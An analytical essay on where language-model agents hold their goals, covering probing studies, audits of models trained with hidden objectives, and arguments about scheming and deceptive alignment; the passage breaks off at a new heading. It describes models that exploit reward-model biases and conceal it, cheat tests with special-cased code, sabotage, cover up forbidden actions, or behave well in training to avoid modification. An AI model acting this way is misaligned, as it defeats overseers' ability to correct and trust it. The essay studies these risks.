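A language model is a neural network that continues text. For any passage, it computes a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and a program picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. A language-model agent is a program that uses such a model to act. The program gives the model an instruction, such as "book the cheapest train to Leeds", with a list of available actions and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes its next action, often after some written reasoning, and the program carries out that action and adds the result to the record. If the next user asks for something different, the agent pursues that instead, using the same model with the same weights.

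The goal of a language-model agent might be in the text, in the activations the model computes as it processes the text, or in dispositions that training has fixed in the weights. The goals in these places can differ. For example, an agent told to book the cheapest train could do so and also nudge travellers towards upgrades because training had rewarded that.

### Goals in plain language

In 2023 two philosophers, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argued that agents of this kind should make advanced AI safer. Their agents call a language model repeatedly for different mental tasks, and store their goals in ordinary language that people can read. The argument runs:

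1. The probability that people lose control of an advanced AI, with catastrophic results, is proportional to how hard it is to align such systems.
2. Language agents make alignment significantly easier.
3. Therefore, language agents significantly reduce the probability of such a catastrophe.

For the second premise, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point to three problems. *Reward misspecification* means developers reward something other than what they want. *Goal misgeneralisation* means a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training, as the maze-solving mouse did when it learned to head for the top-right corner. *Uninterpretability* means nobody can tell why the system does what it does. A written goal could help with each. An engineer who wants a robot in cell 4 can write "go to cell 4" instead of designing a reward. The sentence still refers to the same cell if the corridor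 gets longer, and anyone can read it.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini stress that all of this holds as long as language agents behave as though they have beliefs and desires, even if they don't really have them.

The instruction fits the four marks of an explicit goal well. An engineer can point to it, the model reads it, and replacing it redirects the agent. The program can also prompt the model to check whether the outcome has been achieved, which amounts to a comparison. On the representational account, then, the agent as a whole has a goal much as STRIPS does. But a language agent reads its goal with a trained network, whereas STRIPS uses a search procedure written by engineers.

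### The model that reads the instruction

Suppose two agents have the same written goal, "make all the tests pass", but use different models. One agent repairs the faulty code and the other deletes the tests. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the written goal, since both agents have the same one. Like the stored rules that Cummins discussed, a written goal affects behaviour only through whatever acts on it.

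A reader of the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper raised a related worry. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had worked on an earlier design somewhat similar to language agents, and had worried about attacks on its underlying model. His solutions had significant drawbacks. The reader saw no similar discussion of language agents and asked whether this omission was reasonable.

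Since then, researchers have measured some of the tendencies that models bring to their instructions. *Gram* (2026), from Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive to commit sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of runs. Many of these cases came from what the researchers call "overeagerness", which led to excessive role-playing and goal-seeking. An overeager agent may well be pursuing the goal in its instructions, but its training determines how far it goes when the instructions leave that open. Drexler's argument for limited services depended on a limit to how far a system would go in pursuing its goal.

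The objection doesn't refute the 2023 argument, whose conclusion is only that language agents make alignment easier. Being able to read an agent's goal still helps. But the objection does mean that inspecting the text cannot replace testing the model.

An agent's written reasoning may also contain subgoals, such as "first I need the key", much like the ones STRIPS constructs. But a model can work something out in its activations without writing it down, and this is becoming more common. Anthropic's interpretability team reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the written reasoning of these newer models never mentions some aim, that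 is weaker evidence that the aim is absent than it would be for older models.

### A language model finds its way around a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to look for a language agent's goal in its activations. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025, and gave it a text map of an entire square grid, showing the walls, the model's position and a goal square. The model had to reach the goal one step at a time.

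The researchers first looked only at behaviour. They made 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, ranging from open floors to tight mazes, and ran the agent 10 times on each. It chose an optimal move every time in open grids but only 66.6 per cent of the time in the tightest mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grids, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the agent's moves depended on where the goal was. An agent with a habit of heading for one corner, like the mouse in the maze study, would probably have done worse on some of the altered grids.

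On the dispositional account, the agent has the goal, at least in grids it can navigate, because it adjusts its route to reach the same square from many starting points.

### The useless key

Arghal and colleagues also built grids in which the agent had to fetch a key to get through a locked door and reach the goal. It succeeded in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the agent still collected it in 17 per cent of runs. Of its suboptimal moves, 75 per cent went towards the key. We would expect about half to do so by chance, since most steps take an agent either nearer to a given object or further from it.

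In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and the key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same grid without a key.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the instruction may conflict with associations from training, since keys usually mean progress in a game, and that the agent does not always suppress those associations. That would explain why the agent tends to collect keys, but it would not settle whether collecting them is a second, unstated goal.

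The evidence that the agent has a goal of getting the key is fairly weak. With no door in the grid, the agent ignored the key in 83 per cent of runs. It took the key much more often when two routes were equally short, but then taking the key added no steps. But the results could be the same if the agent did have this goal and a stronger one usually overrode it, just as the mouse sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese.

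An experimenter could put the key behind a wall and check whether the agent goes around it. The experimenter could also add a sentence to the instructions saying that keys are worthless, which is the nearest equivalent to making a rat's food unattractive. If the agent still collected keys just as often, the tendency would look like a habit triggered by seeing a key. Based on the figures so far, habit seems the better description.

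On the representational account, we would need to know whether something inside the model represents getting the key and guides the model's moves. The study doesn't show whether anything does, because the researchers' probes had no label for keys.

### Reading the map

To find out what the model represents, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations at the last three tokens of the prompt, just before it began to reason. They trained probes to predict, from these activations and the coordinates of a square, whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, or lay outside the grid. Applying the probes to every square produced a map of the whole grid, which they call a *cognitive map*.

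A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, got at most 39.1 per cent of squares right. A probe with an extra layer of units, which can detect combinations of activations, got up to 75.7 per cent right. So the information is present, but extracting it takes extra computation. A more powerful probe can do more of that computation itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the model has the map in a form the model can readily use.

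The probe locates the goal only approximately. It labels the true goal square "goal" between 83 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the size of the grid, but gives the same label to several nearby squares. When restricted to one square, its prediction is on average less than two steps from the true one.

The researchers then asked whether the agent's moves made sense on the decoded map. Suppose the goal is four squares to the agent's right, in the same row. A step up is a mistake. But if the model's own map places the goal one row higher, stepping up is a perfectly good move. These are the results for three of the five grid sizes and the average for all five:

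| Grid size | Moves optimal on the true map | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Average of all five | 86.9% | 82.5% | 57.9% |

Arghal and colleagues take the 82.5 per cent as a sign that the agent's actions are broadly consistent with its internal representations. They also infer from the last column that many of the agent's failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

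Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The true map fits the agent's moves better than the decoded map does, so the decoded map can't be a full account of what the agent is acting on. A mistaken move can also fit the decoded map by luck. In an open grid, if the goal is up and to the right, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so a random move has an even chance of fitting. In grids with few walls, 88.4 per cent of mistakes fit the decoded map, compared with 37.4 per cent in the tightest mazes, where fewer moves can be optimal.

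The fit improved, and exceeded the fit to the true map, when the researchers allowed for imprecision by considering the 3, 5 or 10 most likely positions for the agent and the goal. This might be because the agent plans with a vague idea of where things are, as they suggest, but allowing more positions also gives any move more chances to count as optimal.

### What changes when the model reasons

After the model has written out its reasoning, the probe's overall accuracy in reading the map falls from 75 to 60 per cent. The share of goal squares it finds falls from 83 to 56 per cent, as Arghal and colleagues show on their poster for the study.

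Meanwhile, the agent's next move becomes easier to read from its activations. The researchers trained another probe to predict the next 10 moves all at once. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5 per cent from activations after it, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. For longer stretches, the probe did better with the earlier activations. It used them to predict the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, while guessing would succeed about once in a thousand. However, routes often continue in one direction for several squares, so a probe could beat guessing without reading anything as detailed as a plan.

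Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from representing the surroundings broadly to choosing the next step. If they are right, an observer who examined the agent only at the moment of action would find much more information about the next move, such as "right" or "up", than about the square the agent was heading for. The same is always true of Robot B's table. Unlike Robot B, the language agent still has the goal in its prompt and can reread it before every move.

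The last experiment tested whether the activations cause the behaviour. The researchers took activations from a run on a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place and patched them into the original run. This changed the agent's moves only when they patched every layer at once, at either the tokens that spelled out the grid or the token just before the answer. Patching a single layer at the tokens where the probes had worked did not change the moves.

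Arghal and colleagues therefore could not change the map in the places where they could read it. Patching every layer at the grid's own tokens is nearly the same as giving the model a different grid, which would obviously change its route. In the game networks, editing a few channels was often enough to redirect the player. Arghal and colleagues describe their patching experiments as preliminary and leave the causal question open.

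### Knowing where the goal is

Even a successful edit of this map would not have shown that the model represents its goal. The probes' "goal" label refers to a square with a particular symbol on it, and an agent told to keep as far from that square as possible would need the same map. The maze network's cheese channels raise the same problem, since they may only have marked where the cheese was.

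The agent in this study always had to reach the square, so the study could not distinguish a representation of that goal from a representation of the map. A better experiment would use the same grids with different instructions, such as to reach the square, avoid it or count the walls. Researchers could then look for activations that changed with the instruction. If moving those activations from an "avoid" run into a "reach" run made the agent turn away from the square, that would be good evidence that they represent the outcome the agent is meant to achieve.

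Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, offers a useful vocabulary for the difference. Philosophers call beliefs and desires *propositional attitudes*, because each is an attitude towards a proposition, such as that the door is open. Somebody can have different attitudes towards the same proposition, such as believing that the door is open, wanting it to be open, or thinking it 30 per cent likely to be. Chalmers argues that people explain each other mainly in terms of such attitudes and will probably need to explain AI systems that way too. He sees the central challenge as *thought logging*, which means building a system that records all of an AI's relevant attitudes as they change.

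An engineer could easily write a thought log for the STRIPS planner by copying the list of facts in its memory under "believes" and the goal formula under "wants". For GPT-OSS-20B, a probe can supply part of a proposition, such as "the goal square is in row 4", but can't show whether it belongs under "believes" or "wants". To fill in such a log, Chalmers considers probing, other current methods, and philosophical theories of what gives mental states their content.

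Arghal and colleagues present their study as work of this kind and call the decoded map the agent's beliefs, which seems fair. On the evidence so far, they have found something like beliefs about where the goal is, but researchers have to infer the agent's desire to reach it from the prompt and the agent's behavior.

### A model trained to please its graders

A goal that training has put into a model's weights may not appear in any prompt. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic studied this by training a language model to have a hidden objective and then challenging other people to find it.

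In a common training method, a *reward model*, a separate network that has learned to imitate human ratings, scores a language model's responses. Reward models have biases, and the language model's learned objective was to exploit them, whether or not this helped the user. For instance, it might put chocolate in a recipe where it didn't belong, because it had learned that reward models give this high scores. It also learned not to reveal what it was doing. Four teams of people investigated the language model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

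Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They did it in three steps:

1. They trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models. These documents only supplied information, such as that reward models favour responses that recommend films.
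2. They showed it pairs of responses and trained it to prefer the one that exploited more of the biases. They left out every example involving five of the biases.
3. They had another AI try to get the model to reveal its objective, and trained it to prefer responses that gave nothing away.

The second step matters most for deciding whether the model has a goal or just a collection of habits. The training also increased how often the model exploited the five biases that the researchers left out. It would not have done so if the model had only learned to recommend films, add decimal places and so on. The model had read about those five biases in the documents, so it seems to have combined that information with a general tendency to do whatever reward models favour, much as the rats in the devaluation experiments combined two things they had learned separately.

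An even closer parallel would be to tell the model that reward models no longer give film recommendations higher scores. If it then stopped recommending films, it would be adjusting its behaviour to the outcome, whereas continuing would look more like a habit.

In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues also used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many separate patterns called *features*. Among the 20 features that were most active overall as the model was about to respond, one also became active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by adding unnecessary decimal places, recommending films, advising people to vote or putting populations in brackets after country names. The same feature was active on the invented documents.

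This feature is about the best candidate so far for an internal state behind a language model's hidden goal, because it links many different acts to the idea they share. But it falls short of a goal representation in the sense used here. Before the training, it responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms. The researchers also didn't report switching it off to see whether the model stopped exploiting biases, so it might reflect the behaviour without causing it. They already knew the objective when they chose the feature, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped an auditor who didn't know the objective.

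In a sense, we know where in the weights this objective is, because the researchers left the original weights unchanged and trained a set of additional ones, called an *adapter*. Removing the adapter would restore the original Llama model. But an adapter isn't a goal slot, since nobody knows how to edit it so that the model pleases a different judge. Someone who wanted that would have to train a new adapter, just as Robot B's engineer has to rewrite its table.

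### What auditors can find

AI systems can now carry out such audits themselves. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that found the original model's hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, but when the researchers ran many copies at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Tools for reading the model's activations and searching its training data were key to success. The researchers had used the audited model while developing the agent, so the figures may be too favourable.

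Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, because a single model is a small basis for conclusions about auditing tools. Some of the behaviours are clearly goal-like, such as steering conversations so that users become emotionally attached to the model, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Others are closer to habits, such as becoming increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on.

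An AI auditor could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its 10 final guesses described the hidden behaviour:

| Extra tool | Share of audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied openings of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Many varied first words for the model's response | 51.6% |
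| Adding a pattern for honesty to the activations | 22.3% |

The three successful tools work only on the model's text. Tools for reading or editing activations did worse overall, though they helped with some models. For example, the auditor discovered that one model argued against regulating AI in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. None of the activation tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic.

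Finding relevant activations was not always enough for the auditor to identify a model's behavior. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on documents that described a hidden behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. The models trained on descriptions were much easier to audit. But before the researchers trained them to conceal the behaviour, models of both kinds often described it when asked. A model trained only on demonstrations can therefore apparently come to represent its behaviour explicitly, and not just acquire a disposition.

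The audits were hardest when training had penalised the models for revealing answers. For models that had learned from demonstrations before this training, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues add that deliberately implanted behaviours may leave clearer traces than ones that emerge gradually in ordinary training, so real hidden goals could be even harder to find.

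Results are better when a model has not been trained to conceal things. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an AI auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless ones.

### What does ChatGPT want?

The *AuditBench* models also show why it can be a mistake to look for a goal in only one place. The researchers trained them to play a fictitious AI called PRISM-4. During the audits, the prompt told each model that it was PRISM-4 but didn't mention the hidden behaviour. The prompt therefore determined which character the model played, while the character's traits came from the weights. An auditor who searched only the prompt, or who tested the model only with prompts that lacked the PRISM-4 line, might find nothing wrong.

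Interpretationist philosophers hold, roughly, that a system has whatever beliefs and desires make the best overall sense of its behaviour, so they would not expect to find its goal in a single place, such as one layer of the network. Dennett's intentional stance is a well-known version of this view. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply it to chatbots in *What does ChatGPT want? An interpretationist guide* (2025). An interpretationist must first decide which system the question is about, because the bare network, the network with its standing instructions and a whole agent with tools may each behave differently. The evidence is then everything the chosen system would do.

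In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have internal representations and, separately, whether they have suitable dispositions to act. On the first question, they go through several philosophical theories of representation, including theories based on information, causation, structure and biological function. This division seems right, since evidence of representations is not evidence of dispositions, or the reverse. For example, GPT-OSS-20B could have its map without having any stable desires, and the agent with the useless key could have its tendency without representing getting the key.

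Rajcic and Søgaard would reply that such interpretations depend on the observer's choice of model. But in the audits, the trainers knew what behaviour they had put in the model, so an auditor's interpretation could be wrong, and often was.

### Reading activations at the end of 2026

Interpretability researchers now aim less for complete explanations and more for immediate uses. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. A full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

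According to Lindsey, the team needs to read activations partly because models write down less of their thinking, and partly because investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. Claude and other systems have attacked real computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Translating internal activity into text is turning out to be practical, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

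The tools are improving quickly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version of a "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It is better than earlier versions at finding the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, such as a fact it needs to reach an answer but never writes down.

A list of concepts is less informative than a thought log. If the lens showed "key" while an agent crossed a grid, the agent might be going to fetch the key, or it might only have noticed it. To find out, an investigator would have to move the key, change the instruction or edit the activations, and watch where the agent went.

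## Do arguments that AI will scheme assume a goal slot?

An investigator who moves a key and watches where an agent goes assumes that the agent would act the same way if nobody were watching. That assumption fails for an AI that behaves well only while people can still correct it. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses *scheming* for one version of this problem, in which an AI performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later for itself or other AIs. An AI that flatters its raters to get high ratings is deceiving them, but it is scheming only if it wants the ratings as a means to power.

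Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a somewhat better-than-human AI that understands its own situation, pursues goals coherently, and has been through standard training on varied, long, real-world tasks. This estimate is conditional on the AI pursuing goals. Someone who thought training had a one-in-five chance of producing such an AI, and that no other kind could scheme, would put the overall chance at 5 per cent. The overall estimate therefore depends partly on what pursuing a goal requires, and whether it requires a goal slot, a separable place that holds the goal and redirects everything else when its content changes.

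### The wrong corner at the right time

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known example of scheming. An agent moves around a grid of nine squares in five runs, or episodes. The training program rewards it for reaching corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. The program can change the agent only after the first two episodes. If the agent goes to B in either of them, the program replaces its objective with reaching A.

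| Strategy | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B at once | B | A | A | A | A | 1 |
| Go to A until training ends | A | A | B | B | B | 3 |

An agent that knows all this achieves its own objective better by going to A at first. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment* and give three conditions for it. The agent's objective must extend past the next change to its weights, the agent must know what training is selecting for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end.

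A lookup table could produce the same behaviour. It would list "go to A" for episodes 1 and 2 and "go to B" for every later episode, and nothing in it would represent B as the outcome to achieve. But we would have no particular reason to expect training to produce that table, because a table that listed "go to A" for every episode would earn the same reward, and so would one that listed "go to A" twice and "stand still" after that.

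The case for expecting scheming therefore relies on more than behaviour in training. If the agent has B as its goal and knows the training schedule, that goal and knowledge explain both the good behaviour and the later switch. The agent would also adjust if training lasted three episodes instead of two, whereas the table would switch to B too early.

### What counts as an optimiser?

Hubinger and colleagues base their argument on a definition of an *optimiser* as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". STRIPS is an optimiser in this sense, but Robot B and a bottle cap are not. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but a person did the searching that produced its design. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called this a "very mechanistic" definition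 and mentioned Dennett's intentional stance as one alternative.

The definition separates the *mesa-objective*, which a trained optimiser uses in its search, from the *behavioural objective*, which an observer would infer from what the system does. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, though only the trivial one of behaving like a bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues expect an optimiser's behaviour in new situations to follow its mesa-objective, because the system computes its behaviour from that objective.

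They acknowledge that this step from a representation to a disposition is an assumption. They worry about a system that pushes the world in a coherent but unsafe direction, and say in a footnote that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for that.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has doubted whether "explicitly represented" is clear enough to use in a definition, since it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain explicitly represents. If the brain explicitly represents nothing, the definition would exclude people, whom Hubinger and colleagues themselves use as their example of optimisers that evolution produced. Ngo also objected that the definition groups planners with training programs that only make small local improvements.

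Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use a looser definition. A policy plans towards internally represented goals if:

1. It represents outcomes, meaning high-level features of its surroundings that it could influence.
2. It represents what it expects each available plan to bring about.
3. It consistently relies on both kinds of representation when it acts, picking actions that it expects to produce outcomes it favours. Those favoured outcomes are its goals.

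According to an endnote, a stricter version could require an internal reward or utility function, as Hubinger's definition does, but it is hard to specify precisely what would count as one.

Despite the name, this definition doesn't require a goal slot. The policy has to represent outcomes and predictions, but its preference for some outcomes over others could be a disposition spread through its weights. Suppose a corridor robot correctly predicts where each move would take it, and its wiring makes it choose the move that brings it closer to cell 4. It would meet all three conditions without storing the entry "goal = 4". Robot A has that entry but makes no predictions, so it would fail the second condition.

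Ngo and colleagues think such a policy would have two reasons to behave well in training if it understood how training works and had broad goals that conflicted with what people want. High reward would make people more willing to trust and deploy it, and would make training less likely to change its goals. Training would then reinforce the goals that had led to the good behaviour. The argument assumes that the system predicts and compares outcomes, but not that an engineer could redirect it with a single edit.

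### Clean and messy minds

Carlsmith discusses the goal slot directly in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, a section of the 2023 report. A mind with *clean* goal-directedness divides into a goal slot and a goal-pursuing engine made up of knowledge, reasoning and skills. In a *messy* mind, goal pursuit emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires triggered by particular situations, and it is hard to separate goals from abilities or beliefs.

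Carlsmith thinks people are somewhere in between. People can work out how to do an unfamiliar task on the first try, which suggests they have an engine that can serve many goals. But someone who had no wish for a cookie can also walk past a jar and notice that they have already reached into it. A bond trader with good rules of thumb may beat one who reasons through every trade, although the same rules would fail in another market. Because all real minds have limited time and memory, Carlsmith expects even quite advanced AIs to stay somewhat messy.

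Messiness affects how well a schemer could do its job. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for work on a factory farm. Bob is an animal rights advocate who plans to give his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money, but loves doing the farm's tasks efficiently. Bob resembles a schemer because he works for the sake of another goal. If Bob had a clean mind, he could do the work as well as Fred in pursuit of that goal. But a real Bob would probably handle the animals too gently and be distracted by horror, because his compassion affects how he works as well as what he works for. Some people do manage this separation, such as spies who work for governments they despise.

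Carlsmith also suggests that scheming may need a cleaner kind of goal-directedness than ordinary helpfulness does. An assistant that answers short requests could earn much of its reward from good habits, such as noticing what a user probably meant. A schemer would have to base those habits on a calculation that good behaviour leads to power, and be ready to drop them if the calculation came out differently.

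AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game StarCraft, adapts to its opponents in ways that reliably help it win, but it is brittle in unfamiliar situations. To be a schemer, it would have to win games because it had worked out that winning would bring it power after training, which takes far more goal-directedness than playing StarCraft does. AlphaStar is an extreme case, but Carlsmith raises the possibility that scheming also takes far more goal-directedness than doing scientific research or acting as a personal assistant.

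I think this suggestion is right, but a system can be "cleaner" in this sense without having a goal slot. A schemer's calculations have to be able to override its habits, and that can be true of a mind whose goals are spread across many parts. But a system can make the calculation and still fail to act on it. In the chess network Leela, later layers often overrode a winning line that the network had already found.

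### Counting goals

One of the main arguments for expecting schemers is what Carlsmith calls the *counting argument*:

1. To get high reward, an AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to do well in training.
3. So there are more possible schemers that get high reward than possible non-schemers.
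4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

For example, if training rewards an AI for collecting gold coins, a non-schemer has to want gold coins or something closely tied to them. A schemer could want to maximize paperclips, staples, or happiness over all time. Carlsmith puts more weight on a weaker, "hazy" version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think training avoids it.

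Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning gives a false result when applied to a network trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition. Nearly 100 million other additions are possible, with 19,999 possible answers to each. There are therefore astronomically more ways to get all the training examples right and the rest mostly wrong than to get everything right. Counting these ways would lead us to expect the network to memorise its examples and fail on new ones, but it learned to add.

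Networks that memorise their training data and fail on new data do exist, and other researchers made some on purpose by rewarding them for bad answers on a second set of examples. These networks scored almost perfectly on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training does not produce them, even though their weights were often close to those of the networks it does produce.

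Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which says that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. Half of the cubes have sides under 1 centimetre if every length is equally likely, but only an eighth of them do if every volume is equally likely.

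Carlsmith replied in the comments on their essay that counting is still reasonable when we know very little. If a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and all we know is that a man ate out there on Saturday, we should take seriously the idea that he ate Chinese food. But the example works because the man chose between restaurants, whereas training adjusts weights. Whether possible goals are like restaurants depends on whether the network has a separate part that could hold one goal or another.

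### Counting programs instead

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope's essay had counted the wrong things. Hubinger would count programs, imagining a computer that reads an endless string of random bits. If a program needs *k* particular bits at the start, the computer runs it with probability 2<sup>−*k*</sup>, whatever bits follow. The general rule for addition takes far fewer bits than a list of 992 memorised answers, so it is far more common among random programs. This way of counting correctly predicts that networks will learn to add.

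Hubinger then supposes that a model consists of a world model, a search procedure and an objective, and that schemers and non-schemers differ only in the objective. Suppose that the intended objective takes 10 bits. A long-term objective takes 6 bits to make it long-term and another 8 to say what it is about:

| Objective | Bits that have to be exactly right | Share of random programs |
|---|---|---|
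| The intended one | 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| One particular long-term objective | 14 | 1 in 16,384 |
| Any long-term objective | 6 | 1 in 64 |

Each of the 256 long-term objectives is rarer than the intended one, but together they are 16 times as common, and any of them would lead to scheming.

Hubinger accepts that the result depends on the assumptions. It would reverse if "long-term" took more bits to specify than the whole intended objective. Another commenter pointed out that many different objectives might lead to high reward without scheming, and Hubinger agreed. If 32 such objectives took 10 bits each to specify, together they would be twice as common as the schemers. One of the essay's authors objected more broadly that what is true of random programs need not be true of neural networks.

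The calculation assumes a goal slot. Hubinger can count objectives separately only because the model has been divided into knowledge, search and an objective, a division that Hubinger calls not very realistic. In a network without that division, we would have to count whole networks, including all the habits that earn them reward. So even if almost any long-term goal would lead a model to scheme, it doesn't follow that almost any network would scheme.

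### Goals first or behaviour first?

Belrose and Pope think that many people who worry about scheming rely on *goal realism*, their name for the view that an AI's goal is more fundamental than its behaviour and explains it. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying the principle of indifference only to the variables that explain the others. Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's proposal, but they point out that it would rescue the counting argument if the AI had a goal slot. We could then count goals but not behaviours, so the comparison with addition would fail.

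They defend *goal reductionism* instead, the view that "goal-talk is just a way of categorizing certain patterns of behavior". On this view, an AI learns heuristics that activate in different contexts, and people may or may not find it useful to sum these up as a goal. This is closer to Dennett's view than to the dispositional account, on which a tendency to reach an outcome is a fact about the system, whether or not anyone finds it useful to describe.

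Wentworth replied that a reductionist could reduce goals to an internal mechanism, such as Robot A's stored number and the rule that uses it, rather than to behaviour.

Belrose and Pope had tried to answer this in a footnote, arguing that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in some possible situation, since a change that never affected behaviour would have no practical consequences. The corridor robots are a counterexample to the claim about practical consequences. Robots A and B behave identically in every situation, but an engineer can redirect Robot A, and not Robot B, with a single change. This matters for scheming because training makes small changes to a system's insides, so two networks with the same behaviour today could become very different after more training.

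Carlsmith replied that someone buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there, and they represent both the goal and how the ticket will help them achieve it. Any theory of goals, he argued, has to allow for explanations of human behaviour like this one. But he also conceded that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AIs had goals only in a thin, behavioural sense.

Belrose and Pope also compare goal realists with Fodor, who asked how natural selection could produce a frog that aims at flies rather than at small black dots, when the same snaps of the tongue catch both in the frog's surroundings. Belrose and Pope answer that the frog has no precise inner target, and that evolution and training need only produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. Wentworth called this correct but very incomplete. Ambiguity about what the frog aims at is harmless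 as long as the dots are flies, but the worry about scheming concerns an AI's first real opportunity to take power, a situation it may never have met in training.

### What a slot costs

Even if a goal slot is possible, training may be unlikely to produce one. Belrose and Pope quote Beren Millidge's argument in *Orthogonality is expensive* that fully separating a goal from the machinery for pursuing it is too inefficient to be the default. A system that can take any goal has to keep information that is useless for its present goal, in case it matters for another one. It can also use fewer shortcuts that work for only one goal. The corridor table that covers every target is much larger than Robot B's for the same reason.

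Another of Millidge's essays, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, explains the alternative. A direct optimiser works out each problem afresh. An amortised optimiser learns from a large set of solved problems and generalises to new ones, which takes a lot of computation to set up but little to use. One example is the network that learned from Stockfish's estimates and played chess at grandmaster level.

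But a goal slot doesn't always add to what a system has to store. Robot A covers every target with one number and one comparison, because the same rule works throughout the corridor. That is less to store than even Robot B's table. The amount of storage a slot requires depends on how much the different goals have in common. Wentworth argues along these lines that training could favour general-purpose search because it compresses many solutions into one procedure, but doubts that this happens in current types of network.

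Wentworth also objected that training a system as a whole doesn't prevent it from developing separate parts, since evolution shaped whole organisms and they still ended up very modular. One of the essay's authors answered that the idea of modularity was too vague to be useful. The example does show that separate parts can arise without anyone designing them, but not that goals would be among those parts. People have very distinct organs, yet they seem to have goals without a tidy slot for them.

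The best reason to expect a goal slot in a general-purpose AI is that it must be flexible enough to handle many different requests from users. However, a slot for users' requests would not hold a schemer's goal. A language agent's prompt is already something like such a slot, and anyone can read it. A schemer would also need a lasting aim that determined when to follow the prompt and when to stop. Training a system to pursue many different goals on request doesn't obviously give it a goal of its own.

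### The hospital planner
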